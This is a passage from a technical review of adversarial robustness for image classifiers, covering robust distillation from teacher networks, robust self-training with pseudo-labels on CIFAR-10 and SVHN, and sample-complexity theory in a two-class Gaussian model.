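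Progress since 2021 has been slow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, retrained the main methods under one protocol:

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Teacher? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| TRADES | No | 47.6% | 22.7% |
| Squeeze training | No | 50.0% | 26.0% |
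| ARD | Yes | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| RSLAD | Yes | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| AdaAD | Yes | 52.0% | 27.8% |
| CGARD | Yes | 52.5% | 28.5% |
| *The teacher itself* | | 54.3% | 29.2% |

*Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, from Li and colleagues.*

AdaAD, from 2023, compares the two networks on the same image, perturbed to make their outputs differ as much as possible. CGARD, the new method, searches for two perturbed copies, one for each network, and requires the teacher to be at least as confident in the true class on its copy as on the original. CGARD therefore needs the true label, and it improves on RSLAD by one point or less. The teacher was trained with squeeze training, so the fairest measure of what a teacher adds is the gap between CGARD and the squeeze-trained student, which is about 2.5 points on both datasets.

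### Robustness from unaltered images alone

A student network can inherit some of its teacher's robustness even when it trains only on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 with 44.5% robust accuracy using clean images and no labels. A student with the same architecture reached 40.1% robust accuracy, and a MobileNetV2 student reached 38.2%. Students of an ordinarily trained teacher scored zero.

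Matching a robust teacher's outputs doesn't reliably make the student robust. The large TRADES teacher had 56.6% robust accuracy, but its student reached only 21.7%, and the student of a large adversarially trained teacher reached 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, students gained almost no robustness. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes also matching the two networks' gradients with respect to the image.

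Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, investigated which part of the teacher's output transfers its robustness to the student. They distilled a ResNet-18 with 41.5% robust accuracy into another ResNet-18 on clean images, then repeated the distillation with altered targets.

| Targets for the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
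|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in an ordinary teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

*CIFAR-10, under the first two attacks of AutoAttack, from Seguin and colleagues.*

The third row is the most informative. The teacher misclassified about a fifth of the training images, and correcting those mistakes left targets that amounted to the true class plus a level of confidence. These targets transferred practically no robustness, so the student seems to need the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes for each image. Keeping the top three logits intact preserved almost 80% of the transferred robustness, and keeping seven preserved 99%.

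How long the teacher had trained also mattered. A checkpoint from epoch 20 of 200 produced a student with nearly 40% robust accuracy. The final checkpoint produced one with 0%, although that teacher was still robust itself. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because by the end of training the teacher is so confident on its training images that its soft labels are close to the true labels.

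### Soft labels against true labels

Several of these groups also ran the same method with and without true labels in the student's training.

| Where the true label entered | Attack | With true labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui: extra loss on the student | PGD | 88.4 / 55.5 | 88.2 / 57.6 |
| Goldblum: 5% of the ARD loss | PGD | 84.7 / 46.3 | 82.6 / 50.4 |
| Goldblum: 5% of the loss, clean images only | PGD | 91.6 / 9.7 | 76.9 / 38.2 |
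| Zi: the attack in RSLAD | AutoAttack | 84.4 / 49.9 | 83.4 / 51.5 |

*Clean / robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.*

In every row, leaving out the labels raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. This is probably because cross-entropy on a true label rewards higher confidence until the correct class has a probability of 1, while a robust teacher's targets give that class a probability well below 1. The pattern may not hold on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, Goldblum's group gave true labels 7% of the weight in the ARD loss because including them helped. In all four rows, the teacher had already been trained on the labels withheld from the student.

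### When a stronger teacher makes a weaker student

Zi and colleagues noticed that as they used larger and more robust teachers, a ResNet-18 student first improved and then got worse. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

Size is only part of the explanation. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) ran RSLAD with some of the strongest public models as teachers. A teacher with 73.7% robust accuracy produced a ResNet-18 student with 44.1%, worse than the 46.5% from TRADES with no teacher. A teacher with only 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%. Two other teachers both had about 64% robust accuracy, but the larger one's student reached 50.9% and the smaller one's reached 41.1%.

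The bad teachers also all assigned almost all the probability to the true class, even on images perturbed to fool the student. Their soft labels were therefore nearly the same as true labels, and their students showed the usual robust overfitting. These scores are from the end of training. Stopping early would have helped, since the 44.1% student had scored 5.4 points higher under PGD at its peak. Mixing true labels into a good teacher's outputs also made its students less stable.

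A follow-up paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), traces the damage to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each architecture, with different methods and random seeds, and counted the images that all 60 failed to learn robustly. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet, so a large teacher can robustly learn many images that a small student can't.

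A teacher's confidence does harm on images whose identifying feature the student can't represent. The KL gradient on the student's perturbed output is here the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes and the student is stuck at 0.5 on such an image. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and the student can only reduce its loss by memorising noise in that one image. Lee and Chung proved for a simplified two-layer network that this memorised noise eventually ruins robustness on new images, and that an uncertain teacher prevents it.

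They also tried five distillation methods with one confident and one uncertain teacher. The students averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. This difference was larger than any between the methods, but with only two teachers, other differences between them could have contributed to it.

The 2025 paper partly remedies this by giving more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. This raised the 73.7% teacher's student to 50.3%, still below the student that the 56.9% teacher produced with plain RSLAD.

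A teacher can also be wrong about an image that the student's attack has altered. Introspective adversarial distillation, which *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes as partial trust in the teacher, then gives the teacher less weight and relies more on the student's own output on the clean image. However, the method needs the true label to judge when the teacher is wrong. In the 2026 comparison by Li's group, it scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10, below RSLAD, which uses no labels.

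### What the teacher costs

On one GPU, Seguin's group needed 1.7 hours to train an ordinary ResNet-18, 18 hours to train one adversarially, and 3.8 hours to distil one on clean images. ARD saves no time over adversarial training because it still attacks the student at every step. Goldblum's group measured 41 hours for each, not counting the time to train ARD's teacher. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights, took 5 hours but reached only 37% robust accuracy. A robust teacher therefore makes most sense when someone has already published one or when many students will share it. Otherwise, an ordinary teacher also keeps true labels out of the student's training and takes about a tenth as long to train.

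## Labelling the extra data with a model

An ordinary classifier takes little compute to train and is accurate on unaltered images, so it can label images that no person has labelled. Self-training, one of the oldest methods in semi-supervised learning, trains a model on the labelled examples, uses the model's most likely class for each unlabelled example as that example's pseudo-label, and then trains again on all the examples. A pseudo-label contains less information than a teacher's soft label because it is a single class, but the labelling happens only once, and any training method that expects labelled images can use the enlarged dataset.

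### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues adapted self-training to robustness by using a different training method in each round:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way, with cross-entropy loss and no attacks.
2. Run it once on every unlabelled image and record the most likely class as the pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss.

The third step minimises

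$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde x_i, \tilde y_i)$$

where the tildes mark the unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels, and w sets how much each of them counts. The weight is there because the extra images may be less relevant than the labelled ones, and their labels are usually less accurate.

Any robust loss can be used. The main experiment used TRADES with a weight of β = 6 on the stability term. In the running example, an attack swaps the model's probabilities of 0.67 for cat and 0.24 for dog. If the pseudo-label is "cat", the loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.42 = 2.93. If it is "dog", the loss is 1.41 + 6 × 0.42 = 3.93. The stability term contributes 2.52 in both cases, because neither that term nor the attack uses the pseudo-label.

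The labelling model and the final model were both WideResNet-28-10 networks, which are wide residual networks with 28 layers. The labelling model trained for 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 96.0% accuracy on the test set. It then labelled 500,000 images that another classifier had picked from 80 Million Tiny Images because they resembled the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues couldn't measure how many of these pseudo-labels were right, because the web images have no true labels.

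Each training batch held 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images. The pseudo-labelled set is ten times larger, so each of its images appears a tenth as often as a labelled image, which amounts to w = 0.1. Over 39,000 weight updates, the network went through CIFAR-10 about 100 times and the web images about 10 times. This took 28 hours on four GPUs. Longer training would probably have helped a little, but the ten attack steps per update required a lot of computation.

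### Why the labelling model isn't robust

A classifier that any attacker can fool can still provide labels for training a robust model. It labels only unaltered images, once, before robust training begins, so attackers have no opportunity to fool it, and only its accuracy on those images matters.

Robust training would make the labelling model less accurate. The published TRADES model classifies 84.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary classifier. If those rates carried over to the 500,000 web images, the TRADES model would mislabel about 75,000 of them and the ordinary classifier about 20,000. The new network's stability has to come from the third step, which trains it to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image. Uesato and colleagues describe the result of such training as a smoothed version of the original classifier, given enough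 unlabelled data.

### Results on CIFAR-10

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2017) | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial pre-training | ImageNet, with labels | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |

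*CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under the most damaging attack tried on each model, from Carmon and colleagues.*

Robust self-training beat TRADES by 7.1 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 points in clean accuracy, although raising one usually lowers the other.

The row for ordinary self-training separates the effect of the images from the effect of the training method. It uses the same 500,000 images and pseudo-labels, but trains without attacks in both rounds. The resulting model has no robustness, and its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points above that of the labelling model, whereas the same images add nearly five points to the clean accuracy of a robust model.

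The comparison with TRADES slightly understates the new method's gain, because the TRADES model was a somewhat larger network. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own architecture with the TRADES settings, early stopping and no extra images, it reached 54.1%, so the gain is 8.4 points. Without early stopping, training on the smaller dataset led to robust overfitting, while the run with 500,000 extra images showed none. Altering the existing images helped less than adding new ones. A model trained without extra images scored 47.5%. Cutout, which blanks out patches, raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, a set of stronger alterations, left it almost unchanged at 47.4%.

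The 2019 attacks were weaker than the ones researchers use now. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports robust accuracy of 58.6% to 59.8% under AutoAttack for this set-up, depending on how the learning rate falls during training.

### What true labels would add

The web images in the CIFAR-10 experiment have no true labels, so nobody can compare training on their pseudo-labels with training on true ones. That comparison is possible with SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, because people have labelled its 531,000 extra images. Carmon and colleagues could hide those labels and train with pseudo-labels, then train again with the true ones.

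The experiments used a smaller network and a perturbation budget of 4/255, since training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results. All images had equal weight because the labelled and extra images come from the same source. The last two columns of the table below split each model's error under attack into natural and boundary error.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
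|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% | 5.3 | 19.4 |
| The same + 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| The same + 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% | 2.5 | 11.1 |

*SVHN at ε = 4/255. Accuracies from Carmon and colleagues; errors, in percentage points, calculated from them.*

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points with pseudo-labels and by 11.1 points with true labels. Pseudo-labels therefore gave about 96% of the gain from true labels. The remaining 0.4 points are not much more than the variation between repeated runs, and they come entirely from a difference in natural error. The model trained with true labels classified unaltered digits slightly more accurately, but its predictions were no more stable.

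Ordinary training on the same data gives a very different result. The labelling model, trained on the 73,000 labelled images, scored 96.6% on unaltered test images. Self-training without attacks raised this to 97.1%, while using true labels raised it to 98.2%, so pseudo-labels captured only about a third of the gain. This is what one would expect if clean accuracy depends on the labels and stability depends mostly on the images.

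SVHN is an easy test for pseudo-labels, though. The extra digits are easier to read than those in the test set, and the labelling model mislabelled only 1.6% of them. The two robust runs therefore differed in only about 8,500 of their 604,000 labels.

### UAT-FT and UAT++

Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test, starting from far fewer labels. Their first method, unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets (UAT-FT), is nearly the same as robust self-training. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images assigns the pseudo-labels, and ordinary adversarial training replaces TRADES in the last step. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ therefore meets the perturbed image instead of the clean one:

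$$\max_{x'} \; -\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x')$$

The second method, UAT++, adds the consistency loss of UAT-OT, the method with online targets:

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x') + 5\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \big)$$

For each image, a single attack against $\hat y$ finds the x′ that both terms use, which avoids a second search. Labelled images use the same loss with their true labels. By the end of training, UAT-FT classified nearly 100% of its perturbed training images correctly, while UAT++ stayed below 80%, so the added term seems to reduce memorisation.

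Both methods were tested in the same experiment as UAT-OT, with 4,000 labels kept on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. Fixed targets beat online ones on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, and combining them in UAT++ worked best. UAT++ reached 54.1% on CIFAR-10, almost nine points more than online targets alone.

| Dataset and budget | Few labels only | With pseudo-labels | With true labels | Share of the gain |
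|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 (UAT++) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 2.55/255 (UAT++) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.435 (UAT) | 47.3% | 66.3% | 70.3% | 83% |

*Robust accuracy from Uesato and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other three.*

The paper reports that UAT++ captured over 97.6% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN, and its abstract gives "over 95%". These shares are higher than its own accuracies imply. On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images added 21.6 points and the same images with true labels added 23.0, which gives 94%. On SVHN, the gains were 18.4 and 20.2 points, which gives 91%. The published shares look like ratios of final accuracies, since 54.1/55.5 is 97.5% and 84.4/86.2 is 97.9%. The small difference on CIFAR-10 could be rounding. A ratio of final accuracies includes the accuracy the model could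 reach without unlabelled images, so the CIFAR-10 model that never used them would score 59%.

The corrected shares still support the paper's main point. The ℓ2 result is less impressive, but it comes from a few short runs. At twice that budget, pseudo-labels and true labels came within 1.3 points of each other.

When trained with all of CIFAR-10's labels and extra images from the web, UAT++ and robust self-training scored within about a point of each other under the same 20-step attack. Robust self-training was about three points more accurate on clean images. The two groups used different networks, batch sizes and ways of choosing images, so Carmon and colleagues concluded that the comparison can't show which loss is better.

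The measured gain from UAT++ was much smaller when Uesato and colleagues used a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Under this attack, a 34-layer network trained with UAT++ and 200,000 web images scored 53.4%, only 0.8 points above TRADES with a network of the same depth, compared with a lead of 5.1 points under the weaker attack. A 106-layer network raised the score to 56.3%. Uesato and colleagues argue that the larger dataset needs a deeper network, because the 34-layer one had low robust accuracy even on its training images. However, they did not train a 106-layer network without the extra images, so some of the improvement may come from depth alone.

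### A later comparison on SVHN

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison of labels on SVHN in 2025, with smaller amounts of extra data. Their paper is about choosing a useful subset of the unlabelled images. The best method favours images about equally close to two clusters in the labelling model's internal features. These images tend to be near the border between two classes.

| Extra images used | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
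|---|---|---|
| 1%, selected | 95.2 / 82.7 | 95.6 / 82.9 |
| 10%, random | 95.3 / 82.0 | 96.3 / 82.7 |
| 10%, selected | 96.1 / 86.3 | 96.7 / 86.3 |
| 20%, selected | 96.2 / 86.6 | 96.4 / 86.5 |

*Clean / robust accuracy on SVHN under PGD at ε = 0.015, in percent, from Ghosh and colleagues.*

True labels changed robust accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points. This agrees with the 2019 result and is in one way a stronger test, because it used images near a class border, which a classifier is most likely to mislabel. Correcting their labels still made almost no difference. The paper also gives figures for all 531,000 extra images, but these match Carmon and colleagues' figures to the decimal, so they probably don't come from a separate run.

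Neither comparison of true labels with pseudo-labels on SVHN used AutoAttack, so it is unknown how much true labels would add under that attack. AutoAttack gives much lower scores than PGD on this dataset. Ghosh and colleagues report 86.0% under PGD but 75.3% under AutoAttack for training with all the extra images and pseudo-labels, compared with 75.6% and 68.3% without extra images. The extra images add 10.4 points under PGD and 7.0 under AutoAttack.

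### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues also tested how many wrong labels UAT-FT can tolerate. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and used the first half only to train labelling models. In the second half, they kept the true labels for 4,000 images and gave the other 16,000 labels with a controlled share of errors.

The experiments used two kinds of labelling error. Random errors replace the true class with a wrong class picked by chance. Correlated errors are the mistakes of a classifier used to label the data. The experiments varied the number of correlated errors by training this classifier on anywhere from 500 images, which gave a 48% error rate, to 20,000 images, which gave 7%.

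| Errors | Little change in robust accuracy | With about half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From 1% to 20% wrong | 8.0 points above the best method without unlabelled images |
| Correlated | From 7% to 23% wrong | 6.3 points above it |

Robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points even when half of the pseudo-labels were wrong at random. The training set always included the 4,000 true labels, so at most about 40% of all its labels were wrong.

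Random labelling errors partly cancel out. If half of the cat pictures get a random wrong label, each of the nine other classes receives between 5% and 6% of them, so "cat" is still by far the most common label for pictures that look like cats. A classifier's mistakes, however, follow a pattern. If it labels every long-haired dog as a cat, the pseudo-labelled data contain no evidence that long-haired dogs are dogs.

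When Uesato and colleagues trained without attacks on labels with correlated errors, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for every additional point of label error. Robust accuracy fell much more slowly. They suggest that the model mainly learns from the unlabelled images to keep its predictions stable, which doesn't require correct labels. If a dog picture is labelled "cat", adversarial training still teaches the model to call it a cat under every perturbation within the budget. To do that, the model has to learn features that an attacker can't easily change, and those features may carry over to other images.

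The SVHN comparison supports this explanation, since replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels left the boundary error unchanged. The main CIFAR-10 result fits it less well, because about two thirds of the 7.1-point gain over TRADES came from fewer mistakes on unaltered images, and that improvement should depend on accurate pseudo-labels. So the tolerance for labelling errors may be greatest when the model starts from few labels and has most to learn about stability.

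### Improving the labels

Later in 2019, Zhang, Han and colleagues, a different group from the one behind TRADES, reached another conclusion about label quality. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, they argue that poor pseudo-labels are what limits robust self-training. They gave the unlabelled part of CIFAR-10 labels of varying accuracy and adversarially trained a small residual network on each version. More accurate labels improved both clean and robust accuracy, and these gains grew with the number of unlabelled images.

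These experiments again started with 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN. Classifiers trained only on these images correctly labelled about 73% of the remaining images in CIFAR-10 and about 82% in SVHN. Adding more unlabelled images can't improve these rates, because the classifiers never train on them.

The simplest remedy is to train the labelling model on its own confident guesses and then relabel everything, repeating this several times. But training on a confident wrong guess makes the model more confident in it. To avoid this, co-training uses two networks. They train on the labelled images in different orders, and a loss term pulls their outputs on unlabelled images together, so that one can correct the other. In practice, after about 350 passes the two networks were almost identical and made the same mistakes.

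Zhang and colleagues kept the two networks from becoming too similar with deep co-training, which also trains each network on images perturbed to fool the other, so that they don't develop the same weak points. This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and 89–92% on SVHN, with higher figures when more unlabelled images were available. After labelling, they trained the final model with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. It had higher clean and robust accuracy than robust self-training on both datasets, with every network and training method they tried.

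These results are compatible with the tolerance for errors that Uesato and colleagues found. Robust accuracy in the earlier experiment hardly changed with up to 23% correlated errors, while the simple labelling model here got 27% of labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues also set the TRADES weight to 1 instead of 6. In the example with cat and dog, this shrinks the stability term from 2.52 to 0.42, so a wrong label has more influence on training. Better labels are therefore worth some effort when the labelling model is wrong about a quarter of the time or more, but there is much less to gain at the 4% error rate of the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

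### How many labels are still needed

For ten classes, a few thousand true labels are enough to match robust training on a fully labelled dataset, provided there are plenty of relevant unlabelled images.

Carmon and colleagues varied the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by keeping between 2,000 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They added the images that lost their labels to the 500,000 from the web, so every run used the same 550,000 images. With 8,000 labels, the final model was at least as robust as TRADES trained on all 50,000. With 2,000, it was only about two points less robust than TRADES. With few labels, the robust model classified unaltered images slightly better than the model that produced its pseudo-labels. A better labelling method would probably have raised these scores, since the labelling model trained only on the labelled images.

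The results Uesato and colleagues report for different numbers of labels also support this. UAT++ scored 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000, while adversarial training with true labels on 36,000 images scored 55.5%. Cutting the labels from 4,000 to 2,000 lowered the score by 2.2 points, and halving them again lowered it by 4.2. On SVHN, where digits are easier to tell apart than animals and vehicles, 1,000 labels were enough to reach 84.4%.

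Ghosh and colleagues got much worse results with few labels. They kept the unlabelled set at 50,000 web images and compared two labelling models. One was trained on the available labels, plus some unlabelled images when labels were scarce. The other was CLIP, a public network pretrained on a large collection of internet images and text.

| True labels | Labelling model's clean accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy with CLIP (86.8% clean) |
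|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.8% | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 87.0% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 90.5% | 58.2% | 57.4% |

*CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.031, from Ghosh and colleagues.*

Their CLIP results cast doubt on their conclusion that the quality of the labelling model has a large effect on the final model. CLIP's accuracy was 86.8% in every row, yet the robust accuracy of the final model rose from 40.5% to 57.4%. In the first row, using CLIP instead of a labelling model with 78.8% accuracy added only 0.7 points. The number of training images, however, did change from row to row. They left out the images without labels instead of adding them to the unlabelled set, so the total fell from 100,000 to 50,500. This probably explains most of the difference from the results of Carmon and colleagues, who kept all 550,000 images in every run.

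The label counts in the 2019 studies leave out some labels that the experiments used. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 labelled images from each dataset for tuning, more than twice the 4,000 labels that their CIFAR-10 models trained on. Carmon and colleagues chose their web images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, even in the runs that kept only 2,000 labels. They expect that a classifier trained on fewer labels would have done nearly as well, but they did not test one. The model with the highest score, 62.5%, used all 50,000 labels, or 5,000 per class.

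## Estimating how much unlabelled data is needed

An experiment can show that 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images are enough on one dataset, but not how those numbers would change on another. To work that out, researchers use problems simple enough to solve mathematically. In the standard one, from Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning provably takes far more examples than ordinary learning. Later work proved that nearly all of the extra examples can be unlabelled.

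### The two-class Gaussian model

Each input is a list of d numbers, and its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The vector μ has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. The learner doesn't know μ, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

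Carmon and colleagues set the noise to $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that $n_0$ is roughly the number of labelled examples that ordinary learning needs. In a worked example with ε = 0.25, $n_0$ = 100 and d = 10¹⁰, the noise is σ = 1,000. This is a thousand times the signal in any one coordinate, so a classifier must combine millions of coordinates to tell the classes apart.

A linear classifier has a direction θ and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The simplest way to learn θ is to flip the sign of the negative examples and average everything:

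$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \mu + \text{noise}$$

Each term in the sum is μ plus independent noise, so averaging n terms keeps μ and reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to σ/√n.

Both kinds of error have exact formulas. With Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t,

$$\text{clean error} = Q\!\left( \frac{\mu^\top \theta}{\sigma \|\theta\|_2} \right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left( \frac{\mu^\top \theta - \varepsilon \|\theta\|_1}{\sigma \|\theta\|_2} \right)$$

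The formulas differ only in the term $\varepsilon \|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of θ's entries. As with the linear model earlier, this term is the most an attacker can change the score.

### Why a good direction fails under attack

With 100 labels, the noise left in each coordinate of the average is still 100 times the signal, and the learned direction θ is almost at right angles to μ, with a cosine of 0.01 between them. The classifier still gets about 84% of unaltered inputs right, because if θ has length 1, an input's score is on average 0.01 × √d = 1,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000.

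The attacker's ten billion shifts of 0.25 all push the score the same way. Together they move it by about 20,000, or 20 times the average margin, so the classifier gets almost every attacked input wrong. This is worse than always answering "+1", which would be right for half of them.

More dimensions widen this gap. To classify unaltered inputs, the cosine between θ and μ only has to reach about σ/√d, which shrinks as d grows. To withstand the attack it has to exceed roughly ε, however large d is. As long as the cosine is small, averaging n labelled examples gives a cosine of about √n/σ. Solving for n gives

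$$n \approx n_0 \ \text{ for clean accuracy}, \qquad n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sigma^2 = \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{n_0 d} \ \text{ for robust accuracy}$$

In the worked example, this is 100 against 62,500. A robust classifier exists, because the true direction μ leaves a margin of at least 75 standard deviations even under attack. The difficulty is finding that direction from noisy examples.

### What the theorems guarantee

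| Training data | Formula | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | $n_0$ | Clean error at most 1/3 |
| Up to 339 labels | $n_0 \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0} \,/\, (8 \ln d)$ | Robust error about 1/2 or more, with any method |
| 250,000 labels | $4\, n_0 \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$ | Robust error at most 0.1% |
| 100 labels and 18 million unlabelled inputs | $288\, n_0 \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$ | Robust error at most 0.1% |

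*The Gaussian model with ε = 0.25, n₀ = 100 and d = 10¹⁰, calculated from the theorems in Carmon and colleagues. Errors are averages over the random training data.*

These numbers are illustrations. The guarantees in the first, third and fourth rows hold only when $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is larger than some constant. Carmon and colleagues prove that the constant exists but don't calculate it, so we don't know whether the value here, 625, is large enough.

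The second row is the main result of Schmidt and colleagues, and it covers every learning method, including non-linear ones with unlimited computing power. They assume that μ is random, so the learner knows nothing about it in advance. The learner's best estimate of μ from a few noisy examples has only small entries. If all of them are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples, and no classifier can do better than chance on average.

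The constants are loose in both directions. A more exact formula from the same proof still gives a robust error of almost 50% with 1,200 labels. At the other end, putting the averaging classifier into the error formula shows that fewer than 100,000 labels would be enough, instead of 250,000. The theorems don't determine what the best possible method could achieve between 1,200 and 100,000 labels.

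### Why self-training works here

Carmon and colleagues analyse a simple version of self-training. It averages the 100 labelled examples to get a first classifier, uses this to pseudo-label the unlabelled inputs, and then averages those inputs with their pseudo-labels. A correctly labelled input contributes +μ to the average and a wrongly labelled one contributes −μ, so the result is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \gamma = \text{share of correct pseudo-labels} - \text{share of wrong ones}$$

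If two thirds of the pseudo-labels are correct, γ is 1/3. Adding more unlabelled inputs doesn't change γ much, but it keeps reducing the noise, which in each coordinate is about σ divided by the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs. The final classifier's direction therefore gets closer to that of μ. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on its direction, so it doesn't matter that γμ is shorter than μ.

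The averaging argument requires noise that is independent of the labels, but here the noise helps determine the pseudo-labels. For example, a negative input gets the label "+1" when its noise points strongly along the first classifier's direction. This does little damage, because the pseudo-label depends on the input only through its score in that one direction out of ten billion. In all the directions at right angles to it, the noise is independent of the pseudo-labels and still averages out.

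The constant of 288 is large mostly because the proof assumes only that γ is at least 1/6, which corresponds to 58% correct pseudo-labels. A pseudo-labelled input is worth γ² times as much as a labelled one, so this assumption alone multiplies the requirement by 36. In the worked example, the first classifier is right 84% of the time, so γ is 0.68 and γ² is 0.47. About 540,000 unlabelled inputs should then be as useful as 250,000 labelled ones, far fewer than 18 million.

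By the same calculation, raising the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 84% to 96% raises γ² from 0.47 to 0.85, which cuts the number of inputs needed by a little under half. This fits the experiments in which robust accuracy fell only slowly as labelling errors increased.

The lower bound also applies to unlabelled inputs. A learner given labels could always ignore them, so 339 inputs are too few with or without labels. With self-training, only 100 of the examples need labels.

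### Learning from a single label

Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem with just one labelled example. If the noise is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, then with high probability their version of self-training has a robust error of at most 1%, given one label and

$$m \ge c\, \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

unlabelled inputs, where c is a fixed constant that they don't calculate. Up to such constants, this equals the number of labelled examples that the averaging method needs.

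With d = 10¹⁰, the limit on the noise is about 10, a hundredth of the noise in the worked example. With this little noise, a single labelled example gives a classifier that makes almost no mistakes on unaltered inputs, though an attack with ε = 0.25 still defeats it. By the error formula, about seven labelled examples alone would be enough for robustness, so at this size the theorem saves about six labels. The theorem is mainly about how the data requirements grow with d, since the number of unlabelled inputs grows with √d while the number of labels stays at one.

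Zhai and colleagues also need only one label, but instead of pseudo-labels they use the top principal component, the direction in which the unlabelled inputs are most spread out. Because the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, this direction is close to that of the line through μ and −μ. The labelled example then shows which end of the line is the positive class.

Ignoring constants, their theorem requires on the order of d unlabelled inputs instead of √d, which here means ten billion instead of 100,000. The difference may come from the proof, which assumes more inputs than dimensions, rather than the method. Carmon and colleagues remark that one can also use principal components to exploit unlabelled data in this model.

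### Irrelevant inputs and inputs from elsewhere

So far, every unlabelled input has belonged to one of the two classes. Carmon and colleagues also consider a collection in which only a fraction α does, while the rest is pure noise centred on zero. The irrelevant inputs add no signal, so the average becomes αγμ plus as much noise as before. To restore the ratio of signal to noise, the total number of inputs has to grow by a factor of 1/α²:

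| Relevant share α | Total unlabelled inputs | Relevant ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 million | 18 million |
| 0.5 | 72 million | 36 million |
| 0.1 | 1.8 billion | 180 million |

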